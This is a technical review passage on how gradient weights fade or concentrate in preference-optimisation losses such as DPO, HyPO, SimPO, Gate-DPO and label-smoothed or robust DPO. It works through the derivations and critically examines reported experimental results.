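The policy is indifferent between the two responses at Δθ = 0, where z = −βΔref and the weight is βσ(βΔref). For this pair, the weight there is 0.018β. By the margin equation for DPO, e^z + z − 1 = β²t, the pair trained alone reaches this point at β²t = 57.6, and the last quarter of the distance takes 62% of that time. A pair with Δref = −10 reaches it at β²t = 2.7. Because the weight stays positive, training keeps moving the pair toward the correct ranking, but a run of fixed length may end before the policy ranks it correctly.

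### How common pessimistic pairs are

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this effect premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. They computed Δref on the UltraFeedback training set for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pretrained model, a supervised fine-tuned one and one trained further with SimPO. Using a stronger reference reduced the number of pessimistic pairs but did not eliminate them. Even with the SimPO model, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic.

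A pair can be pessimistic because its preferred response is longer, even when the reference model doesn't misjudge quality. The margins use log-probabilities summed over tokens, and these sums tend to be lower for longer responses. If every token in both responses has a log-probability of −0.5 and the preferred response is 80 tokens longer, Δref is −40. Yuan and colleagues argue that the sign of Δθ matters because the policy works without the reference once training ends. But the policy doesn't write an answer by comparing the total probabilities of two finished responses, so a negative Δθ is an imperfect sign that it will write the worse answer.

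How much the weight fades also depends on β. The table shows the share of a pair's starting weight that remains when the policy reaches Δθ = 0.

| Reference margin | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 95% | 54% |
| −40 | 80% | 3.6% |
| −100 | 54% | 0.009% |

### Clipping the reference margin

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO (hybrid DPO), treats a pessimistic reference as neutral:

−log σ(β[Δθ − max(0, Δref)]).

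When Δref is zero or positive, this loss is the same as DPO's. When Δref is negative, the loss no longer depends on the reference, and the weight becomes βσ(−βΔθ), which stays above β/2 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. For the pair with Δref = −40, the weight now starts at 0.982β and falls to 0.731β at Δθ = −10 and 0.5β at Δθ = 0. Trained alone, the pair reaches Δθ = 0 in 5.0 units of time, compared with 57.6 under DPO.

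In a controlled comparison, every run started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Agreement is the share of held-out pairs with a positive Δθ, and win rates are from AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Agreement | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO plus supervised training on preferred responses | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
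| HyPO, clip only | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

The clip improved all three numbers, but perhaps not by preventing gradients from fading. The DPO and HyPO runs used β = 0.01. At that setting, a pair with Δref = −40 starts with a weight of 0.50β under DPO and still has 0.40β, or 80% of its starting weight, when Δθ reaches 0. The clip raises these weights to 0.60β and 0.50β. Unless many pairs had reference margins in the negative hundreds, the gain came from a moderate shift of weight towards pessimistic pairs, not from restoring weight to pairs that had almost none.

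Yuan and colleagues report that a fuller method improves on DPO by a relative 41.2% on average across two model families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. Besides the clip, this method uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts a further 10 from the margin. On the Llama-3-8B base model it reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.7%, a gain of 10.4 points, of which the clip by itself accounts for 4.5. It scored below DPO on GSM8K's maths problems in three of the four settings, including by 5.0 points on the Llama-3-8B base model.

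Clipping can increase the weight on mislabelled pairs. In the worked example, if the rater mistakenly rejected the response that the reference favours, HyPO gives that pair nearly twice DPO's starting weight. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify severe label noise.

### A fading gradient or a wrong target

A pair can also remain wrongly ranked because the loss is lowest at a negative policy margin. In that case, longer training doesn't correct the ranking.

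If raters prefer y⁺ with probability p, adding Δref to DPO's best relative margin gives a best policy margin of

Δref + (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)),

which is negative whenever p is below σ(−βΔref). For the pair with Δref = −40 at β = 0.1, p has to exceed 98.2% before the best policy ranks the pair correctly. HyPO replaces Δref with zero on this pair, so its best policy margin is positive for any p above one half.

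| Probability that raters prefer y⁺ | Best policy margin, DPO | Best policy margin, HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −36 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | −18 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 46 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The sign of the expected weight, β[σ(−z) − (1 − p)], distinguishes slow training from training toward the wrong target. At Δθ = −10, the weight is small but positive when p = 1, so training slowly raises the policy margin. When p = 0.9, the weight is −0.053β, so training pushes the margin back down towards −18. A higher learning rate would speed up training on the first pair, but it would also bring the second to its wrong target sooner.

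Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the observed p is 1 and only the fading gradient remains. But a model generalises across similar pairs, and if their labels conflict, their combined gradient can behave as though p were lower.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only if the best RLHF policy ranks every pair correctly, which requires Δref > −(r⁺ − r⁻)/β, where r⁺ and r⁻ are the true rewards. This condition identifies the pairs with a wrong target, but it doesn't determine whether the methods are equivalent. RLHF's best policy has a margin of Δref + (r⁺ − r⁻)/β, which is also DPO's under the Bradley–Terry model, so both methods rank the same pairs wrongly.

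The proof reaches a different conclusion because it makes two different assumptions about the labels. Where the condition holds, it takes DPO's optimum to be finite, which is right if the data record how often raters disagree. Where the condition fails, it shows that a wider margin always lowers DPO's loss. This is right if each pair has only one label, but it then applies to every pair, including those the reference model ranks correctly.

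Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term (r⁺ − r⁻)/β averaged only 0.20, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7, so 45.5% is in effect the share of pessimistic pairs. The reward scores were probably on a different scale from the one the theory requires, because that average corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters split 50.5 to 49.5. If raters preferred y⁺ 90% of the time and the reference margins followed a normal distribution, about 28% of pairs would have a wrong target.

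Their own method, CPO (constrained preference optimisation), subtracts an offset from DPO's scaled margin:

γ[1/πref(y⁺ | x) + 1/πref(y⁻ | x)].

A positive offset keeps the logistic weight high for longer and raises the target. But the formula as written is unusable for whole responses. With log-probabilities of −60 and −58 and the paper's setting of γ = 0.25, the offset would exceed 10²⁵. The published results make sense only if the code uses much larger probabilities, such as per-token averages.

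To test poor references, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO or CPO on the rest. The share of pessimistic pairs rose to 53%, 57% and 60%. Length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% for DPO, and 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. At the start of training, no pairs had Δθ between Δref and zero. The share in that range rose, then fell quickly under CPO, while many pairs stayed in it under DPO. This is consistent with premature satisfaction, but it would also happen if DPO had a wrong target or were staying close to its poor reference model.

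Yang and colleagues also tried clipping Δref at zero, as HyPO does. This version reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. They don't report a DPO score alongside these, so we can't tell from this comparison whether clipping helped.

### Dropping the reference

SimPO uses no reference model for any pair, so pairs start at different points on the loss curve. The table gives each pair's weight in the first update, in units of β, with β = 0.1 and log-probabilities summed over tokens.

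| Reference margin | DPO | HyPO | Logistic, no reference | Sigmoid, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| −10 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Dropping the reference therefore solves premature satisfaction under the logistic loss but not under the sigmoid loss. With the spread of reference margins that Yang and colleagues measured, about a third of pairs would start a reference-free sigmoid run with 4% or less of the peak weight, again assuming the margins are normally distributed. Putting a sigmoid inside HyPO's clip would have the same effect on pessimistic pairs, so the clip should be used with a loss whose gradient stays large at very negative margins.

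SimPO reduces the spread by averaging log-probabilities over tokens before taking the difference. In the example where the preferred response is 80 tokens longer, the averages are equal and the margin is zero, so the pair doesn't count as badly ranked under SimPO.

Removing the reference from the loss also removes the pull toward the reference model. The logistic loss still contains a penalty that is smallest at z = 0, but z = 0 now means that the policy gives both responses the same probability, rather than that its margin matches the reference's. If raters split 60 to 40 on a pair with Δref = 40, the DPO loss is lowest at a policy margin of 44. The reference-free loss is lowest at a margin of 4, so training on it would undo most of the preference that the starting model already had.

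In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, SimPO beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval in all four main settings, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Besides dropping the reference, SimPO averages over length and adds a target margin, so these results don't isolate the effect of dropping the reference. Xu and colleagues compare two label-smoothed losses and attribute a gap of 2 to 6 points on IFEval to the reference, but their reference-free loss also averages over length and has a target margin.

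### Resetting the reference

Another option is to keep a reference but replace it with the current policy from time to time. At each reset, Δref equals Δθ, so every Δ returns to zero and every weight returns to β/2.

For the worked pair, resetting the reference at Δθ = −10 raises the weight from 0.047β to 0.5β. Δθ then has only 10 units left to rise before it reaches zero, where the weight is still 0.269β. Reaching zero takes 24.8 units of time in total, compared with 57.6 under a fixed reference.

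A reset returns every pair to 0.5β, whether or not the pair still needs training. A pair that started at Δref = 0 and has reached Δθ = 40 goes from 0.018β back to 0.5β, and so does a mislabelled pair that the policy has already fitted.

Resetting the reference also weakens the penalty on distance from the original model, which is how it corrects a wrong target, and the penalty keeps weakening for as long as the resets continue. If each round of training runs until it reaches the best policy, each round multiplies the reference by exp(r/β), apart from normalisation. After k rounds the result is the original reference times exp(kr/β), which is the best policy for a single round with β/k in place of β. With p = 0.9, the worked pair's policy margin would go from −40 to −18 in the first round and to 4 in the second.

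Yuan and colleagues included TR-DPO (trust-region DPO), which updates the reference during training, among their baselines. TR-DPO beat ordinary DPO in all four settings, by 1.4 to 7.5 points on the length-controlled measure. It beat SimPO on both Llama models but on neither Mistral model.

In Xu and colleagues' classification, a frozen reference causes the gradient to decay as the policy drifts, while reference-free methods avoid this decay but risk unlimited drift. The claim about frozen references describes pessimistic pairs well, but in general the shape of the loss causes the decay, and the reference determines where on the curve each pair starts. SimPO is reference-free, yet its logistic weight also goes to zero once the policy's own margin is large, and the same classification lists its weighting as saturating. IPO has a frozen reference, but its weight doesn't fade in either tail.

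### When the rejected response collapses

The weight can also fade on a pair that the reference ranks correctly. A collapse in the rejected response's probability is enough to nearly stop training on both responses, as in the worked pair in the first section.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* proposes a remedy called Gate-DPO. With s⁺ and s⁻ again standing for the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, its loss is

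−log σ(β[s⁺ − g·s⁻]), with g = σ(50(q − q₀)).

Here q measures how probable the rejected response's tokens currently are, and q₀ is a threshold. In the sequence-level version, q is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and q₀ = 0.10. In the token-level version, q is the 10th percentile of those probabilities and q₀ = 0.005. In both, g is near 1 while the tokens are probable and falls as they become unlikely. No gradient flows through g.

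The gate multiplies the gradient of the rejected response by g. It also makes the margin inside σ grow more slowly, which keeps the weight on the preferred response higher. Because the gate scales the two responses' gradients differently, it can change the direction of a single pair's update, which a change of loss function cannot do.

Because q is never negative, g can't fall below σ(−50q₀), so it never switches the rejected response off completely. This minimum is 0.7% for the sequence-level version and 43.8% for the token-level one. The table applies these minimum values to the collapsed pair from the first section, where s⁺ = −2, s⁻ = −52 and β = 0.1. Weights are in units of β.

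| Method | Margin inside σ | Weight on preferred | Weight on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Token-level gate at its floor | 2.1 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Sequence-level gate at its floor | −0.2 | 0.541 | 0.004 |

The paper tested four models, from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, on two datasets. For each of the eight configurations, it tracked the average weight on held-out pairs over the first 4,500 training examples. The table shows how much that weight fell.

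| Model and dataset | DPO | Sequence-level gate | Token-level gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, Anthropic-HH | 43.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-0.5B, Anthropic-HH | 46.9% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, Anthropic-HH | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA-7B, Anthropic-HH | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Pythia-410M, UltraFeedback | 63.0% | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-0.5B, UltraFeedback | 67.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% |
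| Qwen1.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 21.2% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.0% | 6.5% | 14.3% |

Both gates slowed the decay in seven configurations. The paper also describes the token-level gate as at least as good as the sequence-level gate in seven configurations, but by these numbers it was better in only five.

The exception is LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the token-level gate nearly tripled the decay. According to the paper, DPO had little saturation to delay there. Judging from the formula, a more specific cause may be that the gate can increase the margin instead of reducing it. This happens when the rejected response has become more likely than it was under the reference, because s⁻ is then positive and multiplying it by g makes the margin larger. The weight then fades faster than under DPO.

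Some of the slower decay follows from how the gated margin is defined. For any policy with a negative s⁻, the gated margin is smaller than DPO's, so the weight is larger whether or not the model has learned anything more. The changes in probability are better evidence. With Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, the sequence-level gate cut the margin gain from 14.5 to 8.5, but the log-probability of preferred responses rose by 1.2 instead of falling by 11.9. IPO without a gate reached the same margin gain with a fall of 1.0, so a loss with a finite target prevented most of the drop by itself.

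GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 then compared the responses of gated and ungated models. The gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons in each of the 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate. The comparisons used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about nine points. The 32 results are also not independent, because they share those prompts.

Gate-DPO would do little for the pessimistic pair at the start of this section. As long as the tokens of the pair's rejected response remain fairly probable, g stays near 1 and the weight fades just as it does under DPO. HyPO does help with that pair, but it is identical to DPO on pairs that the reference ranks correctly, so the training signal on those pairs still ends when the rejected response's probability collapses.

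## Do easily learned pairs and features starve the others?

All pairs update the same parameters, so learning from one pair changes the margins of others, and therefore their weights in the gradient. When most pairs share an easy feature, learning it can raise all their margins at once and weaken the training signal for the other features in those pairs. Hard pairs gain relative influence on the update, because they keep their weight while easy pairs lose theirs.

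### Rarity and saturation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, which coined "gradient starvation", analyses a class in which every example contains one feature and a fraction λ also contain a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so each identifies the class perfectly. Let a and b be the contributions of the common and the rare feature to the network's output. With the output layer held fixed and cross-entropy as the loss (the logistic loss applied to classification), they grow as

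da/dt = (1 − λ)σ(−a) + λσ(−(a + b)),

db/dt = λσ(−(a + b)).

As a grows, σ(−(a + b)) shrinks, so b almost stops growing even if it is still small. The paper proves an upper bound on what the network learns about the rare feature. If λ = 0.1 and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on examples with only the common feature, its confidence on an example with only the rare feature is at most 72%.

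Most of that gap comes from rarity rather than saturation. If the gradient weight never faded, b would grow at λ times the rate of a, and the confidence on the rare feature would be 72%. Solving the two equations numerically from a = b = 0 gives about 66%, so saturation lowers the confidence by only about six more points.

In an image experiment from the same paper, the researchers brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture, then trained a network to tell them apart. The network scored 100% on test images altered in the same way but 43.2%, worse than chance, on the originals, so it clearly relied on brightness. But brightness was both present as a cue in every training picture and much easier to compute than the shape of an ear, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network relied on it because it was frequent or because it was easy to learn.

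### When both features are always present

In the two-dimensional example in *Gradient Starvation*, neither feature is rare, because every point has both coordinates. A small network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Its training loss was close to zero, although the boundary ran very near some of the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

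The formal result concerns a very wide network, whose output is approximately linear in its parameters, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. A "feature" here is a direction that comes from a singular value decomposition of the network's output gradients, and its strength s is the singular value. Take two features that overlap slightly across examples, with the first stronger than the second. If ρ₂ is the trained network's response to the second feature, the theorem says that

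dρ₂/d(s₁²) < 0.

Strengthening the first feature therefore weakens the response to the second, even though the second is as informative as before. The theorem covers only this pair of features with a small overlap. Its features are mathematical directions, which may not match anything a person would call length or accuracy.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. The loss for an example with margin m becomes

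log(1 + e^(−m)) + (μ/2)m².

With μ = 0.01, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4. In the linear approximation, the penalty also removes the terms that couple the examples, so a strong feature in one example no longer reduces the signal from another.

Spectral decoupling worked well on images. In one test, a digit's colour agreed with its label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale digits. The ordinary and decoupled networks both scored 9.4% on coloured images with the digits removed, so the decoupled network had learned colour too. Its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour.

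In a test on hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell by 3.0 points. The digit and hair-colour results are both somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned the digit experiment using the test conditions and used a variant with four tuned settings for the hair-colour experiment.

### Length and accuracy in preference pairs

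The image results and DPO's formula suggest that this mechanism also applies to preference training, but they don't demonstrate it in language models. A small model shows what to expect.

Suppose the preferred response is more accurate in every pair. Let A be what the policy has learned about accuracy and L what it has learned about length. The scaled margin z is A + L when the preferred response is longer and A − L when it is shorter. Suppose also that length is easier to learn, so that the same gradient weight moves L nine times as far as A. Time is measured in units that absorb β and the learning rate.

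If the preferred response is longer in every pair, z reaches 4.6 after 10.3 units of time, and DPO's weight is then 1% of its maximum. At that point L = 4.14 and A = 0.46. If the responses in each pair had been equally long, A would have reached 2.2 in the same time, so learning length has starved accuracy. On a new pair whose accurate response is shorter, z is 0.46 − 4.14 ≈ −3.7, so the policy has shifted strongly towards the inaccurate response.

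A straight-line loss would prevent the starvation, because A would grow at the same rate with or without a difference in length. But it would still rank the new pair incorrectly, because L would grow nine times as fast as A. Every training pair in this example pushes in the same direction, so no loss function can change the ratio between L and A. A hinge loss with its corner at z = 1, for example, would stop at A = 0.1 and L = 0.9. Spectral decoupling wouldn't change the ratio either.

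Now suppose that the preferred response is shorter in 10% of pairs. These exceptions are the only pairs that reveal the difference between length and accuracy, so much depends on how the loss weights them:

| | DPO | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value of L | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Lowest z among the exceptions | −1.2 | −3.8 |
| Weight of the exceptions at that z, relative to z = 0 | 155% | 9% |
| Time until A exceeds L | 10 | 190 |

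Under DPO, the exceptions gain weight as the policy gets them wrong, and this added weight pushes L down and A up. Under the sigmoid loss they lose weight, and accuracy takes about 19 times as long to overtake length. Doubling the learning rate would make up for the sigmoid's smaller starting weight, but accuracy would still take about ten times as long as under DPO.

Spectral decoupling also works when there are exceptions. If its penalty is added to DPO's loss with μ = 0.01, the loss is lowest when every pair has z ≈ 3.4. Both kinds of pair have that value only when A ≈ 3.4 and L = 0.

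### Hard pairs take over the update

In a batch with 95 pairs at z = 4.6 and five at z = 0, the five hard pairs supply about 73% of the total gradient weight under DPO. Xu and colleagues call this gradient concentration. For DPO, their theorem gives the rate at which the margin of pair j changes:

dΔⱼ/dt = (β/N) Σᵢ σ(−βΔᵢ) (∇θΔⱼ · ∇θΔᵢ).

The sum runs over all N pairs in the dataset. The formula follows from the chain rule and is exact for infinitely small steps on the full dataset. Once pair j has a large margin, its own term nearly vanishes, and hard pairs largely determine how its margin changes. The margin keeps growing if their gradients point in a similar direction to pair j's, and shrinks if they point the opposite way. The paper calls the second case margin collapse.

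The theorem doesn't determine which of these happens, because that depends on the dot products. To connect the formula to real training, Xu and colleagues assume that the dot products between different pairs are independent and average to zero. They call this a strong assumption, since LoRA confines the gradients to a small shared subspace and many maths problems resemble one another. If it held, the interference would mostly cancel, so a widespread collapse would be evidence against the assumption.

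The researchers' main test varies γ, a factor that multiplies the rejected response's change in log-probability inside the loss. At γ = 1 this is the DPO loss, and at γ = 0 the loss no longer directly lowers the rejected response's probability. According to the theorem, a higher γ concentrates the gradient on hard pairs sooner, because it shrinks the weight of pairs whose rejected response has already become less likely than under the reference model. The researchers tracked 50 hard examples and counted a collapse whenever an example's margin rose above 100 and then fell below it.

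| γ | Collapses, MATH | Mean accuracy, MATH | Collapses, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 47 | 91% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 97% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 87% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 89% | 1 |

The collapse counts don't rise with γ. According to the paper, they peak between 0.7 and 0.8, but the highest count is at 0.25, and ordinary DPO had almost no collapses. The threshold also doesn't reliably indicate harm. Under DPO at β = 0.1, a margin of 100 means z = 10, so a pair can "collapse" and remain very well ranked. On GSM8K at γ = 0.25, 44 of the 50 examples collapsed while accuracy was 100%.

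Xu and colleagues suggest that a pair whose margin is collapsing recovers because its weight in the gradient rises again, and they report that margins stop falling near 150. Under DPO, the weight at that margin is only 3 × 10⁻⁷β, far too small to cause the recovery. They acknowledge that their explanation does not fully account for the pattern.

Results from other models fit the concentration explanation better. As γ rose from 0.25 to 1, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% on Mistral-7B, from 96% to 88% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 88% to 82% on Qwen3-4B. But γ also changes how strongly training suppresses rejected responses, so the declines may not come from weight concentrating on some pairs. Logging each pair's share of the total weight would test this more directly.

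### Choosing which pairs to train on

If easy pairs contribute so little, a training run could skip them. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, measure a pair's usefulness as the squared slope of its loss divided by the curvature. With p = σ(z), and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, this is

(1 − p)²/[p(1 − p)] = (1 − p)/p = e^(−z).

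The measure puts pairs in exactly the same order as DPO's loss or its gradient weight, because the slope and the curvature both depend only on z and their ratio falls steadily as z rises. The pairs it ranks as most useful are described as "stable confident errors", on which the model is clearly wrong but the curvature is low. Used as a weight, the measure would be the same as the exponential loss's weight, so it also ranks mislabelled pairs highly once the policy disagrees with their labels.

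Their selection method, SAGE, uses a modified score. In terms of the log-probability changes s⁺ and s⁻, it is approximately

(e^(−βs⁺) + e^(βs⁻))/(total number of tokens).

This score can order pairs differently from their margins. When the policy equals the reference, both exponentials are 1, so the score ranks pairs only by length, shortest first. SAGE keeps every pair at the start of training and gradually reduces the share it keeps to 40%.

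Wu and colleagues computed the usefulness of 4,134 pairs of maths solutions after 50, 150 and 250 training steps. The rank correlation between the early and late checkpoints was below 0.5, so a selection of pairs made early in training would soon be out of date. But a rank correlation doesn't show how far the values moved, and small changes can reorder pairs whose values are close together.

They trained with noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) rather than DPO. NCA applies a logistic loss to each response separately. The table gives average scores on eight maths benchmarks. The first row averages five training runs, and each of the others comes from a single run.

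| Model | All pairs | Random subset of the same size | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.1 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |

SAGE did better than training on all the pairs at every model size, and the five-run comparison makes chance an unlikely explanation for the smallest model's result. The thresholded loss from the first section also dropped easy pairs, but it did worse than DPO. SAGE drops pairs by rank, so it always keeps a substantial share, and it starts with mostly easy material.

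The evidence that curvature matters is weaker. In a single run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, selecting pairs by their current loss scored 36.3, against 37.5 for SAGE. Removing the curvature term lowered scores by 2.9 points on each of two benchmarks, but one of them has only 272 problems, so the drop there is about eight problems. For a single response, dividing by the curvature leaves the order unchanged, so any benefit must come from how the score combines the two responses and their length.

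Wu and colleagues also measured curvature directly in parameter space. The gradient norm spiked in 21% of the steps that included pairs from the top quarter by curvature, compared with 5% for the pairs SAGE kept. Some of this association is expected, because a pair with a long vector ∇θΔθ tends to have both a large gradient and high curvature, whatever its margin.

### Pairs that barely differ

The length of ∇θΔθ can also cause the opposite problem, a tiny update at full weight. The size of a pair's gradient is

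w · ‖∇θ log πθ(y⁺ | x) − ∇θ log πθ(y⁻ | x)‖.

If the two responses are nearly the same, their gradients nearly cancel. When both open with the same 180 tokens, those tokens contribute nothing, because their log-probabilities under the policy are the same in both responses and so cancel in Δθ. If the two gradients have equal length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.99, their difference is a tenth as long as it would be if they were at right angles. To shrink the update as much, DPO's weight would have to fall from β/2 to β/20, which happens at z ≈ 2.9.

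In the extreme case, the two responses are identical, so Δ is always zero, the loss stays at log 2, the weight stays at β/2, and the pair never changes the policy. Wu and colleagues found such pairs in Light-R1, a public set of 3,000 maths preference pairs. After they removed repeated questions and pairs whose two responses gave the same final answer, 1,659 remained.

No link function can fix this, because a link function sets the weight from z alone and so gives a near-duplicate pair the same weight as a very different pair with the same z. AdamW doesn't help either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than that of each pair. The near-duplicate pair would look normal in a log of gradient weights. The warning sign is a margin that stays near zero despite a high weight, and comparing the pair's two texts will usually confirm the cause.

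A pair can be useful even if its gradient is small. When only a few words differ, the gradient contributions from the shared content cancel, and the update concentrates on the words that differ. In the APO experiments, the best results came from answers that GPT-4-turbo had revised as little as possible.

However, when the two responses are similar, the update can also lower the probability of both. This happens if the dot product of their gradients exceeds the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. For example, if the preferred response's gradient has length 1 and the rejected response's gradient has length 1.2, both probabilities fall once the cosine between the gradients exceeds about 0.83.

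GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) can also run out of gradient when the responses sampled for a prompt are all right or all wrong. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, so in these cases every difference (the "advantage") is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Xu and colleagues give the chance of this as p^K + (1 − p)^K, where K is the number of responses and p is the probability that each is right. For eight responses, that is 66% at p = 0.05 but under 1% at p = 0.5. The remedy is to change the prompts or the sampling, since the problem involves no preference loss and is unrelated to the slope of a loss or the similarity of two texts.

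## How can a loss keep its signal without pushing for ever?

DPO keeps widening the margin of a pair it has already learned, IPO stops at a target but lets badly ranked pairs dominate the update, and the sigmoid loss neglects the pairs that the policy gets most wrong. Xu and colleagues try to combine the strengths of these losses by listing five properties that the gradient weight should have:

- It is zero at some finite margin, the resting point.
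- Far from the resting point, its size stays above a positive constant, so pairs approach at a steady rate.
- It falls as the margin passes through the resting point, so a pair that overshoots comes back (stability).
- Its size never exceeds a fixed bound.
- It pushes harder below the resting point than above it.

| Property | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting point | no | yes, at 1/(2τ) | no |
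| Steady approach | on the left only | yes | no |
| Stability | no resting point | yes | no resting point |
| Bounded weight | yes | no | yes |
| Stronger push from below | no resting point | no, equal on both sides | no resting point |

The listed properties favour learning from hard pairs over protection against noisy labels. A loss whose gradient stays steady until the target margin can't flatten at large negative margins, so it gives hard pairs and mislabelled pairs the same strong gradient. Using a single target margin for all pairs also ignores how strongly raters preferred one response to the other.

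### Label smoothing

The simplest way to give DPO a resting point is to treat every label as slightly uncertain. Label smoothing mixes the loss for the recorded label with a small share ε of the loss for the opposite label:

−(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

Since σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), the gradient weight is

β[(1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z)] = β[σ(−z) − ε].

It is zero where σ(−z) = ε, which means e^z = (1 − ε)/ε. In terms of the relative margin, the resting point is

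Δ* = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε).

With β = 0.1, Δ* is about 46 for ε = 0.01, 29 for ε = 0.05 and 14 for ε = 0.2.

This loss has all five properties. With ε = 0.05, the weight approaches 0.95β as Δ → −∞ and −0.05β as Δ → +∞, so it is bounded, stays away from zero in both tails and pushes up to 19 times harder below the resting point than above it. The weight's slope with respect to Δ, −β²σ(z)σ(−z), is negative everywhere, so the resting point is stable.

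The margin equation implies that a pair trained alone from the reference model covers 90% of the distance to this point in about 30 units of time, where one unit is 1/β². DPO reaches the same margin in 16 units.

Subtracting a constant from z inside the loss doesn't have the same effect. Xu and colleagues give the example of Llama 2's reward model, whose loss subtracts a margin based on how strongly raters preferred the better response. The shifted logistic weight is still positive everywhere, so z still has no upper limit. Kruzhilov's centred softplus has no resting point either.

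### Random flips produce the same resting point

Reversing a random share ε of the labels gives DPO the same average weight, β[σ(−z) − ε], so the average gradient on a pair is zero at the same Δ*. Xu and colleagues call the change from unlimited to limited margins a phase transition. IPO already has a finite target, and reversed labels only lower it from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ).

They tested the prediction by training Qwen3-8B with DPO on 500 MATH problems at β = 0.1. The third column below uses the effective β from the earlier section (β/4.4), which they fitted to the run without flips.

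| Flip rate | Predicted Δ*, β = 0.1 | Predicted Δ*, effective β | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 1041 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 61 | 64 |

With one fitted constant, the theory matches all three noisy runs to within about 12%, much more closely than it matched the speed of DPO's growth. With 10% flips on other datasets, the final margin fell from 465 to 44 on the full MATH set, from 257 to 41 on GSM8K and from 160 to 46 on MBPP's programming problems.

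Smoothing and flips are equivalent only on average, though. With a smoothed loss, the loss for each pair is lowest at a finite margin. In a dataset with flipped labels, each pair has one fixed label, so a policy that memorises the labels can widen every margin without limit, in the wrong direction for the flipped pairs. Flips limit the margin only as long as the policy can't distinguish the flipped pairs from the others.

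### Conservative and robust DPO

In 2023, Mitchell proposed smoothing as a defence against noisy labels, under the name conservative DPO (cDPO). But smoothing adds to the effect of wrong labels rather than removing it, because wrong labels already produce a resting point and smoothing moves that point closer to the reference model.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead of adding it. With ℓ as the logistic loss and an assumed flip rate ε below one half, their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

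[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips at rate ε, this equals DPO's loss on the clean labels. The weight for an observed label is

β[σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)].

So conservative DPO lowers the weight of every pair by a constant, and robust DPO raises it by a constant. In units of β, with ε = 0.2:

| z | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 |
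| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

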